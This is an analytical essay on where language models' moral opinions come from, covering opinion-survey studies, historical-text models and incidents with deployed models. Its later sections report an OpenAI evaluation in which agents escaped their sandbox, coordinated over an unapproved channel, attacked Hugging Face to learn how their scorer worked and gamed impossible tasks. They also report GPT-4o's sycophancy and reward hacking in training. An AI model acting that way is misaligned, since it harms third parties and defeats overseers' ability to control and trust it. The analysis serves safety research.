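Researchers can find out whose opinions a model's answers resemble by asking it questions from opinion polls. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. For each question they compared the model's probabilities for the possible answers with the shares of people who had chosen them:

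agreement = 1 − distance / (number of answers − 1)

The distance is how far, on average, answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. For example, a question might have four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all". If everyone in a group picks the first answer and the model always picks the second, the distance is 1 and the agreement is 0.67. If the model always picks the last, the agreement is 0.

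The table gives average agreement for two OpenAI models. Davinci was a base model, and text-davinci-003 had also been through training on human feedback.

| Group of Americans | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

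The base model's answers were closest to those of moderates and people with low incomes, and the tuned model's to those of liberals and people with high incomes. But the tuned model matched every group in the table less closely than the base model did. On most questions it put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, whereas people within any group disagree. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which is higher than any real group of Democrats would give him. On contentious topics, its answers came close to the most common answers among liberals and moderates.

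*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to other countries with 2,556 questions from international surveys. It tested one Anthropic model, which had learned mostly from English text. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America, but they could still be far from the answers of people in all of these places. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, although 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

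Telling the model whose view to take made its answers match that group's opinions only roughly. When Durmus and colleagues asked how a Russian would answer, the model called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 73.9% of the time, compared with about 31% of actual Russians. Asking the questions in Russian didn't bring its answers closer to Russian opinion.

These models are long out of date, and Santurkar and colleagues warn that multiple-choice answers may not match what a model writes in conversation. *ChronoCulture* (2026) gives newer models survey questions with a date added. One question is how far most people in France, in a given period, would agree that we worry too much about the environment and too little about prices and jobs. This test can show whether a model has learned that opinion has changed, but not which period's view it would give as its own advice.

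### Whether the slant comes from the text or the feedback

Comparing base and tuned models helps separate the influence of pretraining from that of feedback. Santurkar and colleagues found that the base models of OpenAI and AI21 Labs reflected the opinions of similar groups of Americans, perhaps because both companies used similar snapshots of the internet. After feedback, OpenAI's models moved toward the opinions of groups resembling the raters OpenAI described hiring for InstructGPT, who were mostly young and college-educated. AI21's tuned model stayed close to the base models. So feedback can change a model's default opinions, but it doesn't always do so.

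The choice of raters also can't explain every gap. OpenAI had hired almost no raters over 65, and its tuned models represented that age group poorly, but so did the base models, which were trained without raters.

Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of training on human feedback and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled. Most of their raters were North Americans, so the feedback and the mostly English pretraining text may have favored the same populations. If so, more feedback from these raters would strengthen an existing slant.

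None of these comparisons held everything else fixed, because the two companies' models differed in size, data and training. Del Pinal and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment, in which safe answers based on different ethical principles moved models' moral outlooks in different directions.

### Training on one topic and testing on another

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) tested whether correcting a model's opinions on one topic would carry over to others. Jo fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters to make its probabilities match the spread of answers in Pew's polls. After fine-tuning, the average distance from people's answers was 0.13 on questions held back from training, compared with 0.22 across the dataset before training.

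Jo then sorted poll questions into eight topics, including religion, gender, politics, the environment and COVID-19, trained a copy of the model on each, and tested each copy on the other topics. Training brought the model closer to public opinion in all but one of the combinations. The largest gains were on trust in institutions after training on COVID-19 or politics, and on the culture around technology after training on technology companies.

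This looks encouraging for value extrapolation, but part of the gain probably comes from the model simply spreading its probability more evenly over the answers. Jo also left the model unchanged and adjusted only its temperature, which controls that spread. This alone cut the average distance from 0.22 to 0.17. A model trained on polls about religion could similarly improve on every other topic by learning that people disagree, without learning what they think about those topics. The results by topic compare each copy only with the original model, so they don't separate this effect from a real transfer of opinion, though the stronger gains between related topics are some evidence of transfer. The model trained on opinion polls also did worse on almost all of the general-knowledge subjects that Jo reports.

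### Models whose text stops in the past

The pull toward present-day moral opinion is hard for today's readers to notice, because the resulting verdicts look like common sense to them. The same effect is much easier to see in a model trained only on older text. Talkie, one of the largest such models, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931.

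In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had Talkie complete sentences about moral questions. They sampled repeatedly for each sentence, kept the coherent, easily understood completions, and favored the most common position. The selected completions described the death penalty for murder and spanking a child who misbehaves as justifiable. They described interracial marriage as unsuccessful because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage."

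talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the developers' page for the model, describes its later training. They fine-tuned it on passages from etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals and encyclopedias of the period. They then used reinforcement learning, with another language model as judge, to make it better at following instructions. Nothing in that description suggests that the judge corrected Talkie's views on race, so on this question the model seems to have fallen back on its text. The manuals may have contributed too, since they came from the same society.

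The judge was a modern model, and Luo and colleagues argue that modern feedback brings modern assumptions back into a historical model. They point out that Talkie can name the US president of 1936. For their own model, which has 7 billion parameters and training text that stops at 1913, they allowed only answers made up of words from a historical passage and a short list of function words such as "the". If they are right, the pull toward the present comes from both stages of training, and removing recent text wouldn't be enough to eliminate it.

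The wording of a prompt also affects which part of the past a model reproduces. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "the Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller of two models continued with an antisemitic stereotype, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one wrote in the style of a demographic study and invented contradictory numbers. After a neutral opening about news from Warsaw, the larger model produced a birth notice. A user who gave only neutral prompts might never discover the prejudice.

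These outputs shouldn't be treated as a survey of people from the period. Yakura and colleagues say that talking to such a model doesn't establish what those people believed, and *Chronologic* (2026) cautions that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds that wrote them. The characters such a model produces also roughly reflect who got into print. The essay *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that they are mostly well-off, literate people such as physicians and journalists, with a surprising number in London.

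Talkie's developers have also released a second model with the same architecture, trained on modern text with the same amount of computation. Researchers could test the pull quite directly by giving both models identical feedback about everyday requests and then asking them new moral questions. The comparison would be imperfect because modern text differs from scanned books and newspapers in more than its date.

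### Slavery in the text of 1850

Suppose developers in 1850 had trained a model on everything in print and given it feedback about ordinary requests. Existing models can't show what its answers about slavery would have been. *Neural Language Models for Nineteenth-Century English* (Hosseini, Beelen and colleagues, 2021) describes models trained on books published before 1850, but these models assign each word a fixed list of numbers and can't answer questions. Luo and colleagues mention a later model trained on London texts, but those texts run to 1875, a decade after slavery ended in the United States.

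By 1850 Britain had abolished slavery in most of its empire, but it was still legal in the American South. Pretraining text from that time would have contained abolitionist pamphlets, defenses of slavery, and much material that took slavery for granted, such as reports on the price of cotton. Enslaved people, who had the most at stake, wrote very little of this text.

If the model simply reproduced the mix, its answer would depend on where the text came from. London printers and Charleston printers would have produced different models. Suppose that 20% of the relevant text was abolitionist. A base model might then give an abolitionist answer about one time in five. Now suppose that feedback makes the model more decisive without changing its leanings, for example by raising each probability to the fourth power and rescaling:

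0.2⁴ / (0.2⁴ + 0.8⁴) ≈ 0.4%

The minority view has almost disappeared, although no rater ever criticized it. Something like this happened to text-davinci-003, which put nearly all its probability on one answer to most poll questions. I find this more worrying for moral change than a political slant, because views that later generations adopt often start out in the minority.

A model might do better by reasoning from principles instead of counting opinions. Abolitionists appealed to principles that most of their opponents also professed, such as treating others as one wishes to be treated. A model that applied these principles consistently could have concluded that slavery should be abolished, even if few people in its training text defended that view. But slaveholders quoted scripture and denied that the shared principles applied to the people they enslaved. The text of 1850 contained the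 argument that later generations accepted, but nothing in the text marked it as the right one.

The result would then depend on how much weight the model gave to arguments compared with custom, and feedback about ordinary requests would hardly affect that. If the raters were slaveholders and their feedback covered slavery, more feedback would have made the result worse. Their considered judgment might have been different after hearing from the people they enslaved, which is one reason it matters which meaning of "intended" we choose.

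### Following moral change or freezing it

One response is to train models on the history of moral change as well as its latest stage. *ProgressGym* (2024) supplies nine centuries of text and 18 models trained on different periods, and sets three tasks for algorithms: keeping up with values as they change, predicting the next change, and managing the influence that people and AI systems have on each other's values. For example, a model in 1850 that had learned how British law was changing could have predicted abolition elsewhere.

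But predicting where opinion is going doesn't establish where it should go. Talkie and the Polish models learned partly from text written after 1850, and their prejudices show that later opinion isn't always better. A model trained on text up to 1850 that correctly predicted the next 80 years of opinion would have predicted those prejudices along with abolition. To learn from progress, an algorithm needs some way to tell which changes in opinion were improvements, and the historical record doesn't identify them.

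*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) examines the opposite danger, that models will stop opinion from changing. The paper defines lock-in as a state in which feedback loops have made a whole population confident in false beliefs. In its mathematical model, people learn from language models that in turn learn from people, and people trust the language models more than they should.

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of people reject a common practice, every model defends it, and this persuades a tenth of the remaining dissenters each year. After ten years, 30% × 0.9¹⁰, or about 10%, still reject it. Developers then train the next model on what people have written in the meantime, so it starts with a stronger prior in favor of the practice. The calculation is the same whether the practice is right or wrong.

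The evidence that this is already happening is limited. In the paper's simulations, the loop reduced the variety of knowledge and values, and the loss was visible before lock-in was complete. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the variety of concepts fell around the release of new model versions, which according to the paper partially supports the hypothesis. But conversations can become less varied without moral opinions doing so, and a new version may also change who uses a chatbot and what they use it for.

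### Whether the pull is a safeguard

People who hope that training will extend values well can welcome this pull. A model that had learned to maximize reported pleasure would recommend the desire-editing procedure to anyone with an unfulfilled ambition. Few people have defended such a policy, so pretraining text makes that verdict unlikely, and a model would adopt it only if relevant feedback favored it. The historical models are consistent with this. Talkie's verdict on marriage is wrong, but the error is familiar and people know how to argue against it. A verdict that no person has held might be harder to recognize as a mistake.

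This pull makes strange verdicts less likely, but not necessarily harmful ones, since support for slavery was once a familiar position too. It also concerns opinions about how people should act, not the expectations about AI systems that may have led Claude models to blackmail.

The same pull can entrench errors that are common now, possibly including how we treat farm animals. An experiment by Yakura and colleagues gives some idea of how today's defaults may look later. They had 240 people predict the moral verdicts of either Talkie or a current OpenAI model. People who predicted Talkie's verdicts lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7. Among those who predicted the current model's verdicts, the rating barely moved, from 5.54 to 5.39. Readers in 2126 may react similarly to today's models, but we can't tell which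 verdicts will bother them.

The pull is also toward the opinions of the people who write the most. If the would-be novelist lives in a community where duties to family usually come before personal ambition, a model whose defaults come mainly from American and European writing may misjudge what she would endorse. She could describe her community in the prompt, but the answers Durmus and colleagues got for Russia suggest she might then get advice suited to a stereotype.

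Pretraining text contains hardly any opinion about the desire-editing procedure, so a model would have to extrapolate from opinions about therapy, antidepressants or cosmetic surgery, which people disagree about. The prior would carry the weight of only a few votes, as in the version of the calculation where ten comparisons moved the estimate from 90% to 45%. A handful of raters, or whoever wrote their instructions, could decide what the model tells every user on a question like this.

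## The behavior of deployed models

Deployed models receive requests that no researcher designed, so their behavior provides a different kind of evidence from the experiments. By 2023, people who had argued for years about AI and human values were disagreeing about what that behavior meant.

### Knowing human values and pursuing them

In a story Yudkowsky wrote long before GPT-4, someone asks a genie to get their mother away from a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. The story illustrates his view that human values are complex, since the wish left out that she should arrive unhurt.

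Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 had weakened the fear behind this story, because it generally gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and did what people meant instead of what they literally said. His argument concerned what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called value identification, which means producing a function that people can consult to learn how good any outcome is. GPT-4 gave its verdicts openly, whereas a system that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent. Barnett expected GPT-4's successors to judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that Yudkowsky, Soares and their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger had expected AI systems to find those values incomprehensible. To show that MIRI had thought value identification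 difficult, he quoted Soares, who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on the post that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the complexity of values matters because developers have to get something complex into a system's preferences, which is harder than getting it into the system's predictions. He compared progress in prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need good bearings, but better bearings are no reason to expect that anyone will build one. Soares added that ethical dilemmas test the wrong skill. A model may know to call an ambulance for a woman in labor whose car has a flat tire, but he said the hard part is finding concepts that still lead to good results when a powerful system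 optimizes for them.

Bensinger expected systems to learn facts more reliably than values, because a system with false beliefs makes bad predictions and gets corrected, while one with the wrong preferences can still predict the economy just as well. He also argued that a system that has learned half of human values is under no pressure to learn the rest. A critic answered that developers supply this pressure. If a model learns never to lie, for example, they can penalize it for telling the truth to a murderer. Like trial and error, this works only where developers recognize a bad verdict.

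Barnett answered MIRI that its researchers had described both specifying human values and making a system care about them as hard, and that specifying them now looked easier. He accepted another reader's summary of his position, that a very short program can now point to roughly human values by asking GPT what is good. An objector said that a program to phone a stranger and ask the same question would be just as short, and nobody would call that progress. One reply was that a stranger is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model can be part of the system it advises. Another commenter made the point from the worked example, that better knowledge helps only if it benefits the intended goal more than rival goals.

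A year later Barnett restated his claim in terms of behavior. He wrote that many theorists around 2015 had expected an AI system to pursue a slightly flawed goal to its literal extreme, but that current language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them.

How models carry out instructions is better evidence than a quiz about values, because carrying out an instruction is a way of acting on values. But this evidence comes mostly from requests where people can easily tell whether the model understood. Barnett's standard, the judgment of an ordinary person, is also too low for some cases, since a model that met it might still recommend the desire-editing procedure because of an attractive brochure.

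Soares considered training a model only on text from before 1991 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect near-future models to come up with an indirect answer, such as having the machines work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Models trained on historical text, such as Talkie, make a version of this test possible, though Soares thought the test would measure the relevant ability only indirectly.

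One participant who sided with MIRI granted that current models care about people's preferences. He said the remaining question was whether powerful systems would do so robustly, which includes generalizing correctly and not just maximizing human approval.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI first attributed this behavior to focusing too much on short-term feedback (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025).

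OpenAI gave a longer account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User ratings can favor agreeable answers, so they probably increased the flattery further.

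Invented scores show how a modest change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose the main reward slightly prefers a balanced answer and users strongly prefer a flattering one:

| | Balanced answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| User ratings | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Total if ratings count for 10% | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Total if ratings count for 30% | 0.64 | 0.69 |

The flattering answer scores higher than the balanced one when ratings count for more than 20% of the total. Only the weighting has changed, and each signal may look reasonable when developers test it separately.

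In this case feedback favored approval over the intended values, rather than leaving the choice between them open, because the ratings rewarded agreement. OpenAI's written principles, the Model Spec, explicitly discourage flattery, so we know flattery was unintended without guessing what users would endorse on reflection.

The tests missed the problem partly because they relied on similar evidence. Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and got good results on their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for flattery, and it released the model anyway. It now calls that the wrong decision.

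OpenAI recognized the fault within two days of the full release, because excessive agreement is easy to see once people look for it. The novelist's case would be harder to catch, because if a model recommended the procedure and she went through with it, she would report being happy and might well give the advice a thumbs-up.

### Agents that studied their scorer

A more serious failure occurred in July 2026, during a test of how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit software weaknesses. Agents got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* appeared in August, on the same day as an outside investigation by two staff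 members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the outside account by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), describes how the attack began. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but some found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks they couldn't complete. According to OpenAI, the test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198.

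To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret string of characters that it was supposed to obtain by exploiting a particular weakness. Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the string for any task. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their work to check whether they had used the intended method, so they searched for ways to make cheating look legitimate. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI describes the same agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

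On either account, the agents pursued a passing score after giving up on the task the score was supposed to measure. This is close to the difference between approval and the intended values. When an agent could solve its task honestly, doing good work and getting a good score required much the same actions. On impossible tasks the two required different actions, and many agents pursued the score.

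Wijk and colleagues also report that the agents recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly took part.

The incident supports MIRI against Barnett on one point, that a model can give a correct moral verdict and not act on it. The agents could say what was wrong with an action and then do it. This counts against extending Barnett's later claim, that models do what users mean, to agents that work for a long time on tasks they can't complete. It doesn't refute his original claim, which was only that people can ask a model for moral verdicts.

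OpenAI traced much of the behavior to reinforcement learning. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received a positive reward. Reviews of the model's written reasoning found that this kind of cheating had increased during the training runs behind the incident. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had also increased, especially when the expected tools didn't work.

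The message board may have a different origin. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes they generalized from this to improvised, unapproved channels. Training then rewarded some of that improvised cooperation. The developers wanted the agents to cooperate, but the agents extended this to a situation where the developers would have wanted them to work alone.

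### Good conduct in the same systems

These models' behavior depended heavily on their instructions. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises computer systems during the same kind of evaluation. With the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI calls similar experiments with its coding product preliminary, and outsiders haven't confirmed either result. If the results hold up, the models can stay within the limits that the agents ignored, and a modest amount of text is enough to make them do so.

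This is encouraging for ordinary use. The instructions may help a model recognize that an action is out of bounds and act on values it already has. But they may only supply the rule to follow, in which case the model hasn't extended anything. A better test of value extrapolation would leave the relevant rule out of the instructions. For the novelist, that would mean telling a model to be a careful adviser without mentioning procedures that change people's desires.

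Even without any such help, at least one agent refused to join the attack. An excerpt from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes an agent that saw what another was attempting, judged it malicious and decided not to take part. This shows that at least one agent could reach the intended judgment in that situation, but more than 90% of its active peers took part, which is better evidence of how these models usually behaved.

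### What the incidents leave unexplained

People hear about incidents because they are unusual, so a failure rate can't be calculated from a list of them. Even within this evaluation, the rate depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the message board were at most about 6% of the total. But many of the others may have had solvable tasks or never found the board, so their good behavior is little evidence of what they would have done there. The figure of more than 90% is skewed the other way, because it covers only agents that had already joined an unauthorized discussion.

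Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only July 7 to 13. They spent six days at the company and received more than a thousand complete records, but the earlier incidents in training were outside their scope. The claim that training rewarded similar behavior therefore rests on OpenAI's own review. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the outside report, although the investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

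The agents in the hacking evaluation knew that something would score their work, and thinking about the scorer led them to behave worse. The usual worry is that models behave better when they recognize a test. A model that aims at whatever it thinks will score well could produce both good results on an ethics test and bad results here. To distinguish such a model from one with good values, developers need cases in which the model has no reason to expect a score.

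It is also hard to tell how much of the cheating comes from reinforcement learning and how much from the pretraining prior. The prior is fixed before reinforcement learning starts, so an increase in cheating during reinforcement learning suggests that this training caused it. But the models also became more capable, and a more capable agent finds more ways to cheat even if it is no more willing to.

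The effects of the two causes can also multiply. Under the formula for training with a penalty, a reward advantage d multiplies the odds of a behavior by exp(d/β), which is about 1,100 when d/β is 7. If the starting model takes a forbidden shortcut once in 1,000 attempts, the model that best satisfies the training objective takes it about 52% of the time. If the starting model takes it once in a million attempts, that figure is about 0.1%. In this example, improving either the prior or the reward would prevent most of the cheating, even if the other stayed the same.

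Real training departs from this formula, and in some of the midtraining experiments, reinforcement learning weakened what the model had learned from the documents. On the persona account, rewarding cheating could also change which character the model plays, and so how it behaves in unrelated situations. Developers could investigate this by giving copies of the model saved at different stages of training the same impossible tasks, tools and instructions. OpenAI has published curves for cheating-related behavior over part of one training run, but not a comparison with the model before reinforcement learning.
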